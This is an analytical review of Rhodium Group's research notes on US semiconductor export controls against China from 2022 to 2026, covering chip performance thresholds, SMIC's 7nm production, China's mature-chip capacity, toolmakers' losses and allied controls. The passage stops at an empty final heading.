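# Rhodium Group's analysis of US semiconductor export controls since October 2022

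## The US chip controls and Rhodium's work on them

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules and has changed them repeatedly since. Rhodium Group, a research and advisory firm, published a note on each of the three big packages that BIS issued under President Biden, and a few more on Chinese chipmaking in between. Its analysts examine what the rules cover, estimate who loses sales, and judge how far the controls can hold back China's chip industry.

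Rhodium Group has operated since 2008, and its staff of 70 covers China's economy and, separately, climate and energy. Its *Our Principles of Independence* describes the firm as a private company wholly owned by its partners, with clients in government, business and philanthropy. In that document, the firm commits to keep final control of everything it publishes, to disclose the sponsor of any commercially funded public research, and not to lobby.

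Reva Goujon has worked on the series throughout. She leads client engagement for Rhodium Group's China corporate advisory team and was previously a geopolitical forecaster at Stratfor. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, worked on the early notes, starting with *Freeze-in-Place* in October 2022. In *Running on Ice*, Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023) surveyed the chips that Chinese firms could still make. Julia Hess, also of the Stiftung, was one of its four authors. In *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) covered the October 2023 revision of the controls. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Ben Reynolds and colleagues (2026) treat semiconductors as one of eight layers of AI competition, which also include energy, raw materials and cloud computing.

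*Running on Ice* and *All In* both carry the masthead of Rhodium Group's China Corporate Advisory practice, which Rhodium says sells strategy and risk advice to large technology, industrial, retail and services companies that do business in China. *Running on Ice* addresses questions such a client would have: which chips the controls don't cover, where Chinese suppliers will gain ground, and how likely Washington is to later blacklist a supplier the client has come to depend on. It gives far less space to how much the controls slow Chinese military programmes. The disclosure at the end of *All In* rules out payment from companies mentioned in the note, but outsiders can't verify this because Rhodium describes its clients by type and not by name. None of this is a reason to doubt the figures, but these notes will tend to emphasise commercial risk over military effect.

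### How a chip is made, and where the US can interrupt it

Engineers first design the circuit, using electronic design automation software. The three leading suppliers of that software each have most of their staff in the United States, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American firms also design the best AI chips. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, helped by CUDA, the software most AI programmers had come to rely on. Chip design is the most direct American chokepoint. The US government had already begun to use it in August 2022, when it implemented a multilateral agreement to restrict the software needed for the next type of transistor. Kleinhans and colleagues expected that restriction to hold Chinese designers of phone chips at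 roughly the 3nm process node.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28nm or 7nm, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Many chip design firms own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The US has indirect leverage over foundries because every advanced chip factory needs US technology, as CSIS points out. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with that technology, so BIS can forbid a Taiwanese foundry to make a chip for a Chinese customer, though neither company is American.

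The third step is the supply of tools, the machines that deposit, etch, print and inspect the layers of a chip. The toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American. Their machines need constant repair and advice from the maker, so Washington can restrict support even for tools that a Chinese factory has already bought. But a Dutch company, ASML, dominates lithography, the printing of circuits with light. China cannot buy ASML's newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Its chipmakers have used the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes to get finer features. This method is slow and expensive, and it lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. One source of US leverage over ASML is its San Diego subsidiary Cymer, which makes lasers for ASML's machines.

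Memory and packaging come last. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to supply data fast enough, and packaging joins the pieces into one product. The American position is weakest here because the big HBM suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The four chokepoints that CSIS listed in 2022 were AI chip designs, design software, manufacturing tools and the components of those tools, not memory chips or packaging. BIS did restrict the tools for making advanced memory, but it did not restrict HBM itself until December 2024, when it again relied on foreign factories' use of US technology.

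### The 4800 threshold

To decide which chips are too powerful for China, BIS needs a single measure of computing power. Since 2023 it has called this total processing performance, or TPP. Goujon and Kleinhans give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. In practice, one can usually get the score by multiplying the "TOPS" figure on the chip's datasheet by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so halving the precision to double the speed doesn't change the score.

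The original threshold in October 2022 was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, just above it, and its successor, the H100, scores 15,832. Most Chinese designs scored far below the threshold. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* gives two examples: a UNISOC phone chip with 8 TOPS at 8 bits, which scores 64, and a Horizon Robotics chip for self-driving cars with 128 TOPS at 8 bits, which scores 1,024.

At first the ban applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's rate to 400, left its computing power unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, so a score of 4800 was enough by itself. It also added a test for smaller chips, which buyers might otherwise combine. Under that test, a score of 1600 is enough if the chip's performance density, its TPP divided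 by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04, and BIS evidently set the limit with the A100 in mind.

### The rules of October 7, 2022

Rhodium Group found four aims in the first package, one of which was to slow China's high-performance computing because of its possible military uses. BIS restricted chips above the threshold, computers that contain them and related software. It also applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations with ties to supercomputing, so that foreign suppliers could not replace American ones.

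The note takes its title from the next aim, which was to keep Chinese factories from crossing a fixed technological line. BIS drew that line at what it calls advanced nodes: logic chips at 16/14nm or below or with non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the surface of the silicon), NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more, and DRAM memory chips at 18nm or below. An exporter who knows that an item will help a Chinese factory cross the line needs a licence. Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls*, the appendix to the note, explains that an exporter who cannot find out what the factory makes needs one too. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers so that China could not simply build the missing machines itself. The mature nodes that cars and appliances use fall short of the line.

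CSIS saw the same rules as harsher than a freeze. The US had long tried to stay two generations ahead of China, and in CSIS's view the new rules went further, aiming to push China below the level it had already reached. That description is more accurate for a few factories. SMIC had started mass production at 14nm only that year, and BIS now denied that production line equipment, including older models. "Freeze" is more accurate for the rest of the industry, which was still below the rules' threshold and could keep producing at that level.

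The third aim Rhodium identifies is to make blacklisting easier. Foreign organisations on the Entity List may receive controlled US goods only under licence. The Unverified List covers those whose use of American goods BIS has not been able to check. Under the new procedure, a company on the Unverified List has 60 days to show that its end use is not military, or it risks being moved to the Entity List. This shifts the burden of proof from BIS, a small agency, to the Chinese company. BIS put 31 organisations on the Unverified List that day, including the memory maker YMTC, which it moved to the Entity List in December 2022.

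The remaining aim was to compel allies to adopt their own controls. Washington acted alone, with rules that reached foreign companies, and signaled that it would add more if its partners did not act. By early 2023 it had reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands.

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical data, but the US chip controls introduced a rule that applies to "US persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not ship, transfer or service items for advanced chip production in China, or help others to do so, even if the item is a foreign product that US export law does not otherwise cover. For instance, an American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker would need a licence to repair a Japanese machine in YMTC's advanced factory. BIS based the rule on a presumption that advanced chips could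 support weapons of mass destruction.

The rule immediately affected Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all own factories in China. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes an "overnight scramble for licenses" there. Rhodium also warned in 2022 that the rule could backfire, because foreign toolmakers that wanted to sell to China might decide it was safer to do without American staff and parts. BIS seems to have partly accepted this argument, since it wrote exemptions for partner countries into the 2023 revision.

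### A "loaded weapon"

Rhodium began by arguing that these rules gave the US "a loaded weapon to strangle China's indigenous technology development", and that the damage would depend on how Washington applied them. Much of the text leaves decisions to BIS. It can grant or refuse licences, and it could let the one-year licences it gave the Korean memory makers lapse. Its list of controlled tools includes mature equipment, so it could restrict ordinary factories without writing a new rule. Rhodium estimated that American toolmakers would lose $1.4 billion to $3 billion in sales a year if BIS applied the rules narrowly, and $4.6 billion to $5.2 billion if it also applied them to foreign-owned factories in China. Rhodium disagreed with observers who expected a lax regime because BIS was short of staff. It argued that BIS could make an example of a few prominent companies and frighten the rest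 into compliance.

This thesis is hard to refute because it fits a strict BIS and a lenient one equally well. But Rhodium thought BIS was more likely to apply the controls strictly, given the tone of the American debate on China and the risk of a crisis over Taiwan.

### The later rules

On October 17, 2023, BIS tightened the chip thresholds and extended its lithography controls to older DUV machines. On December 2, 2024, it restricted HBM, added 140 companies to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* analyses this package as seven layers that work together. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Exporters had 120 days to comply, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, two days before the deadline. Also in 2025, according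 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and then approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

| Date | Rule | Rhodium's note |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and tools | *Freeze-in-Place* (October 2022), *Running on Ice* (March 2023) |
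| October 17, 2023 | New chip thresholds, older DUV machines | *All In* (November 2023) |
| December 2, 2024 | HBM, 140 Entity List additions | *Slaying Self-Reliance* (December 2024) |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn in May | None known |
| 2025 | H20 restriction and reversal | None known |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | None known |

### What the notes rest on

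Rhodium takes its data on factory capacity from the World Fab Forecast, which is published by SEMI, the industry's trade association, and covers existing and announced factories. SEMI records only the most advanced node at each site, so a plant that makes chips at 20nm, 45nm and 90nm may count entirely as a 20nm plant. Kleinhans and colleagues note this limitation under their chart. Announced factories may also never open. To estimate lost sales, Rhodium starts with the annual reports of the American toolmakers, but it concedes that it cannot separate their tool sales in China from their other business there.

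Dividing the value of imported machines in Chinese customs records by the number of machines gives an average price. Rhodium Group took a steep rise in that average as a sign that Chinese factories were buying more advanced equipment. This inference is reasonable because Rhodium compared the rise with ASML's worldwide prices and found that inflation could explain only a small part of it.

The largest part of most Rhodium notes is a close reading of the rules, down to footnotes and single technical parameters. This is good evidence of what BIS could do, but the loaded-weapon thesis depends on what BIS actually does, and there is little public information about that. BIS used to publish annual reports on trade with China, but according to the Congressional Research Service it had issued none since 2022.

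## What Chinese chipmakers can still make

The October 2022 rules restrict advanced chips. Nearly 90% of chips sold worldwide are mature chips, which come from older manufacturing generations, according to an industry figure that Goujon and colleagues cite. In *Running on Ice* (March 31, 2023), Kleinhans and colleagues argued that the controls would hold China back in advanced chips but leave it free to expand in mature ones.

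Smaller transistors don't improve every product. A phone processor gets better largely by holding more transistors. Apple's 45nm A4 had 149 million, and its 4nm A16 has 16 billion. Power chips, analog chips and microcontrollers (tiny computers that run a single device) gain little or nothing from smaller transistors. A 90nm chip can be state of the art in these markets, so a Chinese factory loses little there by not having the newest machines.

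Many Chinese designs also stay well under the limit on computing power. UNISOC could make its T820 phone chip seventy times faster and still be under it. But a successor to Horizon Robotics' Journey 5 driving chip would exceed the limit with five times the computing power, and in November 2023 Goujon and Kleinhans thought self-driving chips might exceed it within three to five years. Chips under the limit can still depend on foreign foundries. TSMC made the T820 in Taiwan on its 6nm line, which uses EUV machines that no Chinese foundry can buy.

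### How much mature capacity China has

Kleinhans and colleagues estimated that China and Taiwan had about 60% of the world's manufacturing capacity at 20-45nm, a range that suits microcontrollers, with 27% in China alone. They expected the two to have close to 80% of foundry capacity within three to five years, once planned factories opened. The note's summary, however, presents the 80% forecast as a current figure.

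The 60% also covers all factories, including those of companies such as Texas Instruments that make only their own designs, while the 80% covers only foundries. The bars in Kleinhans and colleagues' chart, which include planned factories, add up to 3.89 million wafers a month for China and Taiwan out of 6.40 million worldwide, or 61%, so new construction can't explain the jump from 60% to 80%. Most of the jump comes from leaving out the companies that make their own chips, which account for almost all American capacity at these nodes. The foundry figure is the right one for a US design firm with no factory to worry about, but it doesn't measure China's growth.

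At 50-180nm, the range for power chips and sensors, China was due to add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month in three to five years, compared with 1.1 million for the rest of the world. Based on the figures in the note's chart, that would raise China's share of capacity from 30% to 33%, but the note's text gives 35%.

### How a mature-chip maker wins customers

Chinese chipmakers need more than capacity to win customers. Five non-Chinese suppliers had 82% of the $20 billion microcontroller market in 2021, and engineers who have learned one supplier's programming software are reluctant to switch to another's.

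GigaDevice, China's largest microcontroller supplier, designed its GD32 chips to be compatible with the STM32 range of the European firm STMicroelectronics, so a manufacturer can often swap one for the other directly. During the pandemic shortage, customers waited 52 weeks or more for most STM32 chips. GigaDevice filled the gap, and its microcontroller revenue tripled from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021. That was still less than 2% of the market, but Kleinhans and colleagues expected fear of US controls, much like the shortage, to give manufacturers in China a reason to line up a local supplier.

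Carmakers are harder to win over. They tolerate about ten defective parts per billion and need a supplier that will still deliver the same chip years later. In 2023, the Chinese chips in cars sold abroad mostly controlled simple parts such as seats, water pumps and lights.

### The forecasts against later data

Rhodium had the direction right and, if anything, underestimated the pace. Its May 2024 follow-up, *Thin Ice*, put China at about 31% of world mature-chip production at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. It also cited a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that China would reach 39% of capacity by 2027. Goujon and colleagues now give 40% for 2025, two years ahead of that forecast, and expect about half by 2030.

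In May 2024 Rhodium Group counted plans to add 4 million wafers a month of mature capacity in China and 3.3 million everywhere else. A year earlier, at 50-180nm, the planned additions in China had been slightly smaller than those in the rest of the world. The 2024 figures cover a wider range of nodes than the 2023 ones, so they don't show how much the plans grew.

Rhodium Group does not always distinguish production from capacity, even though an idle factory still counts as capacity. In *Thin Ice*, it did check whether Chinese factories were idle. Utilisation at SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip was moving towards the global average, and Rhodium judged the evidence of overcapacity inconclusive. There were stronger signs of a price war. The three firms were reportedly winning customers from foreign foundries with lower prices, and competitors responded with cuts of 10% to 30%. Foreign chipmakers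 also have little incentive to build more mature capacity, since a wafer of mature chips sells for a few hundred dollars and a wafer at 2nm or 3nm sells for $20,000 to $50,000.

The other forecast was that Washington would turn to mature chips next. In 2023 Kleinhans and colleagues listed half a dozen tools it might use, which is too many to count as a prediction. Rhodium Group was more specific in *Thin Ice*, where it thought trade sanctions on national security grounds were most likely, through either Section 232 or Section 301 of US trade law. It considered export controls messier because many of the same machines make both mature and advanced chips. By March 2025 the US Trade Representative had a Section 301 investigation open into China's pursuit of dominance in semiconductors, so Rhodium was right about the kind of tool.

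Rhodium was less sure that a tariff would work. Chips from China already carried a 25% duty, but most enter the United States inside larger components, which the duty doesn't cover. Rhodium argued that Washington would have to tax those components and then decide how much of the cost American manufacturers and their customers should bear.

### Memory: an early misjudgment

Some advanced chips can be made without the finest lithography, and Rhodium underestimated how much this would help YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND storage chips. YMTC had almost 5% of world sales when the controls hit it in late 2022. A few months later, Kleinhans and colleagues wrote that the United States had knocked it out of the competitive NAND market. Goujon and colleagues cite figures showing that YMTC had 13% of that market in the first quarter of 2026.

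NAND makers will never need EUV lithography because they raise capacity by stacking more layers of cells rather than shrinking them, according to *Litho World & Commerce*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Stacking depends more on etching and deposition machines, which Chinese toolmakers are relatively good at making. Local machines reportedly make up more than half of the equipment at YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker. Makers of logic chips, the processors in phones and data centres, have no similar way to avoid relying on lithography.

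### Printing fine features with older machines

The finest lines of a 7nm chip are too close together for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. With multi-patterning, the chipmaker splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and prints each in a separate pass. Each extra pass can introduce defects, and the machine has to return the wafer to almost exactly the same position every time, or the patterns won't line up. Engineers call this precision overlay accuracy, and on the best DUV machines the error is 1.5nm or less.

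Making 7nm chips without EUV was well established before SMIC needed to do it. TSMC's first two 7nm processes, in 2018 and 2019, used no EUV, and Goujon and Kleinhans note that Apple sold more than 116 million phones with processors made this way in 2019. Yet according to ChinaTalk, the Dutch ban on EUV sales to China rested on the assumption that only EUV made 7nm possible "at production scale".

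### Why large chips suffer most

A single defect can ruin a chip, and because AI chips are larger than phone processors, fewer fit on a wafer and each defect can waste a larger share of them. Goujon and Kleinhans compare two chips that TSMC made on its 7nm process with DUV machines. Apple's A13 phone processor measures 98 square millimetres, and about 600 fit on a wafer. Nvidia's A100 AI chip measures 826 square millimetres, and only 66 fit. If 20 defects land on 20 different chips, 580 of the 600 phone processors work (97%), but only 46 of the 66 AI chips do (70%).

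Subtraction stops working when defects are more numerous, because several will land on the same chip. If they fall at random on a wafer with N chips, each defect misses a given chip with probability 1 − 1/N. With D defects, the expected share of working chips is then:

yield = (1 − 1/N)^D

The rows for random defects below are an illustration using this formula, not Rhodium estimates.

| Defects on the wafer | Working phone chips (of 600) | Working AI chips (of 66) |
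|---|---|---|
| 20, each on a different chip (Rhodium's example) | 580 (97%) | 46 (70%) |
| 20, at random | 580 (97%) | 49 (74%) |
| 100, at random | 508 (85%) | 14 (22%) |

Going from 20 random defects to 100 raises the manufacturing cost of each working phone chip by about 14%, but more than triples the cost of each working AI chip. A foundry with a mediocre 7nm process can therefore run a reasonable phone-chip business and still struggle badly with AI chips.

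Designers can reduce the failure rate of a large chip by dividing it into "chiplets", smaller pieces that the factory makes separately and then joins in one package. Eight pieces the size of Apple's A13 would each fail about as rarely as the A13 does. Joining the pieces is difficult, and according to Goujon and Kleinhans, SMIC and the packaging firm JCET were still working on it in 2023.

### SMIC at 7nm

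SMIC had reached 7nm before Rhodium wrote *Running on Ice*. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips by taking them apart, reported in 2022 that SMIC had used a 7nm process for a Bitcoin-mining chip, according to the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle. *Running on Ice*, written in March 2023, doesn't mention this. It says that Chinese phone makers could not escape their "heavy dependence on foreign foundries" for leading-edge chips, and that there were no short cuts. That same month, according to CSIS, the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese toolmakers at the centre of a new initiative.

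Later that year Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7nm processor that Huawei had designed. TechInsights found features on the chip that suggested SMIC had made it, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale.

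Outside analysts disagreed about what SMIC had achieved. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared the same Arm processor core on SMIC's 7nm process and a Samsung 4nm process. It found performance and power use about equal, which it attributed partly to good yield at SMIC and poor yield at Samsung. An article in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, instead called the Mate 60's chip a direct result of loose American licensing of chipmaking tools. If that is right, the chip is weak evidence of how SMIC would fare under strict controls. Loose licensing would also be evidence against Rhodium's expectation in 2022 that BIS would probably apply the rules strictly.

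By November 2023 Goujon and Kleinhans had changed their assessment. SMIC now appeared able to mass-produce 7nm phone chips with DUV alone, as long as it could get spare parts and service its machines. They were more cautious about AI chips, writing that SMIC "might" manage them if it accepted high costs and low yields. ChinaTalk had argued in September that a frontier AI chip was "a difference in degree, not in kind" from the Mate 60 processor, and quoted a SemiAnalysis forecast of Chinese chips in the A100's class within two years. The yield arithmetic is compatible with both views, because the process is the same but the difference in degree can be very large.

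Six months later, *Thin Ice* said Rhodium Group had "hypothesized last spring" that Chinese firms could push DUV far enough to make phone processors and AI accelerators, and that SMIC had since confirmed this. The claim directly follows a reference to *Running on Ice*, published in spring 2023, but that note contains no such hypothesis. It never mentions DUV, and it describes Chinese phone-chip designers as relying on foreign foundries. *Freeze-in-Place* had mentioned DUV only as a tool that works at both 14nm and 22nm. Unless Rhodium made the prediction elsewhere, it was presenting its November 2023 view as one it had held that spring.

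### From 2024 to 2026

SMIC could keep expanding partly because Chinese factories had stocked up on machines. Between the first quarters of 2022 and 2024, the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200%, against about 20% for ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide. In December 2024 Rhodium Group also described how some firms got around the rules by building a factory nominally for mature chips beside an advanced one and connecting the two with a "wafer bridge", so that machines bought for the first could serve the second. This practice weakens the division in *Running on Ice* between a closed advanced sector and an open mature one, because access to mature equipment was helping Chinese firms make advanced chips.

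*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, February 2025) cited a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the yield on SMIC's line for Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year. On the simple model above, for a chip the size of the A100, that would mean random defects fell from about 105 per wafer to 60. Goujon and colleagues expected further gains as long as SMIC's foreign machines kept running. In their August 2026 report, they use a 50% yield as the aggressive case for Chinese AI chips, so they don't assume that SMIC has solved the problem of low yields.

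Rhodium Group still places Huawei and SMIC at 7nm. It says SMIC can't move to smaller nodes "without significant yield trade-offs", which doesn't rule out a 5nm chip that is expensive to make. It estimates that China has 7% of world capacity at 7nm and below. TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7nm as Huawei and SMIC have at 7nm, and TSMC and Samsung are already shifting most of theirs to 2nm and smaller.

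Whether China can build its own EUV machine matters most for chips more advanced than 7nm, and Rhodium Group's analysis is inconsistent on this point. In December 2024, Rhodium reported that a Shanghai research centre was working with Huawei on EUV and other new kinds of lithography. The August 2026 report includes a pessimistic scenario for 2035, called "Game Over". In the scenario's main text, China achieves a breakthrough to "EUV-class capability", but in the appendix that sets out its assumptions, China matches foreign toolmakers in everything except advanced lithography and is still held back by its lack of EUV. In the appendix, China has 25% of world capacity at 7nm and below, spread over 7nm and 5nm lines that run on DUV machines. Goujon and colleagues therefore think China could more than triple its share even without EUV, if Western governments loosen their controls on DUV exports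 and Chinese toolmakers keep improving.

In Rhodium Group's optimistic scenario, the United States and its partners give up "the fiction" that controls on tools can freeze Chinese AI chip production at a fixed node, and instead try to keep a lead in the total computing power they can use.

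## Costs and pressure for toolmakers in the US and allied countries

Controls on chipmaking tools reduce toolmakers' sales. The four American toolmakers in Rhodium Group's October 2022 estimate earned $16.2 billion a year in China, about 30% of their revenue. If BIS restricted only Chinese-owned factories, Rhodium Group expected them to lose 9% to 19% of their sales in China, or 3% to 6% of their global sales, a loss it considered manageable. If BIS also restricted foreign-owned factories in China, they would lose about 30% of their sales there.

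### How Rhodium estimated the losses

Rhodium Group used two methods. The first starts from the revenue that Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne earned in China, and assumes that they lose sales in proportion to the share of China's chipmaking capacity that BIS restricts. Chinese-owned factories at 22nm or below had 8.8% of that capacity. With foreign-owned factories included, the share was 32%:

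$16.2 billion × 8.8% ≈ $1.4 billion

$16.2 billion × 32% ≈ $5.2 billion

Rhodium used 22nm rather than the BIS limit because 22nm is the last generation with flat transistors, so a factory at that node can't upgrade without crossing the limit.

The second method starts from SEMI's data, in which Chinese-owned factories at 22nm or below were on course to spend $5.1 billion on tools in 2022 and $4.6 billion in 2023. Rhodium multiplied these sums by the American firms' market share, which its results imply was about 60%.

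| Method | Loss from Chinese-owned factories | Loss from all factories in China |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in China × share of capacity | $1.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Expected tool spending × US market share | $2.8-3.1 billion | $4.6-4.7 billion |

For Chinese-owned factories, the second result is about twice the first. These factories had 8.8% of China's capacity but accounted for 24% of its expected tool spending in 2022, probably because they were expanding and because advanced tools cost more. The second method is more convincing here because toolmakers earn most from growing factories, and capacity only measures tools already installed.

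Both methods count every blocked sale as a loss. That probably overstates the damage, because toolmakers had order backlogs of more than a year and could have sent many of the machines to customers elsewhere. But the estimate also leaves out some losses, which lowers it. It excludes suppliers of chemicals and other materials, who sold $11.9 billion worth to Chinese chipmakers in 2021 and would lose business if new factories didn't open. It also excludes sales that toolmakers might give up out of caution, since the same DUV machine can work in a 14nm or a 22nm process. And it covers only American firms, so it excludes losses at ASML and Tokyo Electron.

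### Samsung and SK Hynix

The higher estimate depends on foreign-owned factories, and Rhodium Group considered the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix the most exposed owners. A memory factory has to upgrade regularly to stay competitive, so without new tools it loses its value much sooner than a logic factory. A logic foundry can keep an older factory in business for years, as TSMC could with its 16nm plant in China and the Taiwanese foundry UMC with its 22nm plant.

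BIS gave both companies one-year licences within a week of announcing the rules. But companies plan chip factories over many years, and neither could be sure that BIS would renew the licences. The rules also benefited them somewhat by holding back YMTC, a heavily subsidised Chinese competitor.

In October 2023 BIS created a temporary general licence for companies from the US and partner countries, valid until the end of 2025. BIS said the expiry date would give these companies "additional time to identify alternative sources of supply". Goujon and Kleinhans took this to mean that the Korean firms and TSMC still depended on American permission and now had a deadline to diversify away from China.

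### Record sales

In the SEMI data that Rhodium used, tool spending in China was forecast to fall from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $15.4 billion in 2023, but foreign toolmakers had record sales there in the two years after the controls. Both of Rhodium's methods assumed that controls could only reduce demand, while these controls also gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy early. The record sales don't by themselves disprove Rhodium's estimate, which compares sales under the controls with what the firms would have sold without them.

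The toolmakers attributed the boom mostly to China's investment in mature chips. In *Slaying Self-Reliance* (December 2024), Rhodium Group agreed that this was part of the explanation but argued that chipmakers hoping to make advanced chips were also stockpiling the best machines they could get. Its main evidence was customs data showing that the average price of imported lithography machines rose about ten times as much as ASML's worldwide average.

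A shift towards better machines explains the gap more easily than ASML charging Chinese buyers more once they became desperate. Rhodium argues that because China accounted for roughly 90% of ASML's non-EUV sales in the first quarter of 2024, a large Chinese premium would have raised the worldwide average price too.

The location and timing of the purchases also support Rhodium's reading. Prices rose most in Shanghai, where SMIC has its 7nm lines, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei is building a network of chip factories. They peaked in the second half of 2023, as the US, Japan and the Netherlands were tightening their rules, and levelled off in 2024. The customs data are good evidence of stockpiling, but they can't show how many of the machines went to advanced production. They record prices and destinations, not uses, and expensive DUV machines can also make 28nm chips, in which Chinese firms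 were investing heavily.

The boom is also consistent with SemiAnalysis's view that toolmakers exaggerated their losses. Douglas Fuller, who wrote the China Leadership Monitor article on the Mate 60, blames loose licensing, which would be expected to lead to high sales. Rhodium found some support for this, reporting concerns that American toolmakers were using subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, run by non-US persons, to keep selling controlled equipment to advanced Chinese factories.

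### How Washington put pressure on its allies

A ban on American tools achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company sells China an equivalent machine. BIS can restrict what US persons do abroad, but not what foreigners do there. It has therefore claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made machines, then offered exemptions to governments that adopt similar controls.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally falls under US export controls only if its share of US content is above a set level. BIS started with lithography in October 2023, lowering that level to 0% for certain machines. According to Goujon and Kleinhans, this let BIS claim jurisdiction even over a machine made without American parts, software or staff. Countries with equivalent controls were exempt, so the Netherlands could keep control of ASML's export licences by accepting the American limits.

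The Dutch had already set their own limits, but they disagreed with the US about overlay accuracy, which determines how well a machine can do multi-patterning. The Netherlands required a licence for immersion DUV machines with an overlay error of 1.5nm or less, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i, released in 2018. The US also restricted machines with an error of up to 2.4nm if they were bound for advanced factories. This rule covered the NXT:1970Ci, which is two generations older.

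ASML and the Dutch government could argue that the US drew its line in the wrong place. DUV machines can reach even 7nm, so a ban that starts at 16/14nm can never be fully enforced. A line at 5nm would be easier to hold because production there depends much more clearly on EUV. Goujon and Kleinhans thought the US and Dutch governments might well agree about what SMIC could do but differed over how far to go to slow it down. They saw room for a compromise in which ASML would keep checking on a handful of suspect factories.

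In December 2024 BIS extended this approach beyond lithography through two new foreign direct product rules. One covers advanced tools made outside the United States. The other covers a much wider range of tools, including many used at both mature and advanced nodes, when the buyer is one of 16 organisations close to Huawei and SMIC. Both contain what Rhodium Group calls a "single chip" provision. On Rhodium's reading, the US can claim jurisdiction over a tool if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, contains even one US chip, as all but a few modern factories do.

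| Country | Position under the December 2024 rules, according to Rhodium |
|---|---|
| Japan, Netherlands | Exempt, with most of the controls on advanced tools already in place |
| Germany | Exempt for now, despite resisting similar controls |
| South Korea, Singapore | Need US licences until they adopt equivalent controls |
| Taiwan, Malaysia, Israel | Need US licences in any case |

Germany matters because Trumpf makes lasers and Zeiss makes optics for advanced lithography machines. Rhodium pointed out that BIS could withdraw Germany's exemption in a later rule if the German government did not cooperate.

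China applied its own pressure by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States within a day of the December rules. It had also recently claimed powers, much like the American ones, over foreign-made goods that contain Chinese materials. Rhodium read this as a warning to Japan and the Netherlands, though it doubted that Chinese officials could enforce such rules abroad.

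### The servicing gap

Machines already in Chinese factories still need maintenance, and American and allied rules on servicing them have differed since 2022. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had to withdraw their service engineers from advanced Chinese production lines immediately. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only the engineers who were US persons.

In December 2024 Rhodium expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their rules soon, perhaps quietly, and was watching for restrictions on servicing. By February 2025 both countries had restricted spare parts and upgrades but still allowed their companies to service installed machines. Goujon and colleagues wrote that the American strategy of severely impairing Chinese chip production was "flawed" as long as this servicing continued. The controls are meant to buy time, and SMIC could use that time to improve its process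 with foreign help.

The toolmakers reply that their departure would help China. Chinese engineers who trained on the foreign machines could soon take over the work, and Chinese toolmakers are already eager to hire them. China would then stop relying on foreign suppliers sooner, and the foreign firms would no longer see what happens inside Chinese factories.

The toolmakers have a commercial interest in this argument, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. SMIC's yields reportedly improved after the American engineers left. That may be because Chinese engineers learned to replace them, as the toolmakers would predict, or because Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed, as Rhodium's argument suggests. The toolmakers' argument is probably weakest for lithography, because China has no company that makes equivalents of ASML's best machines and could supply parts or expertise.

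### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

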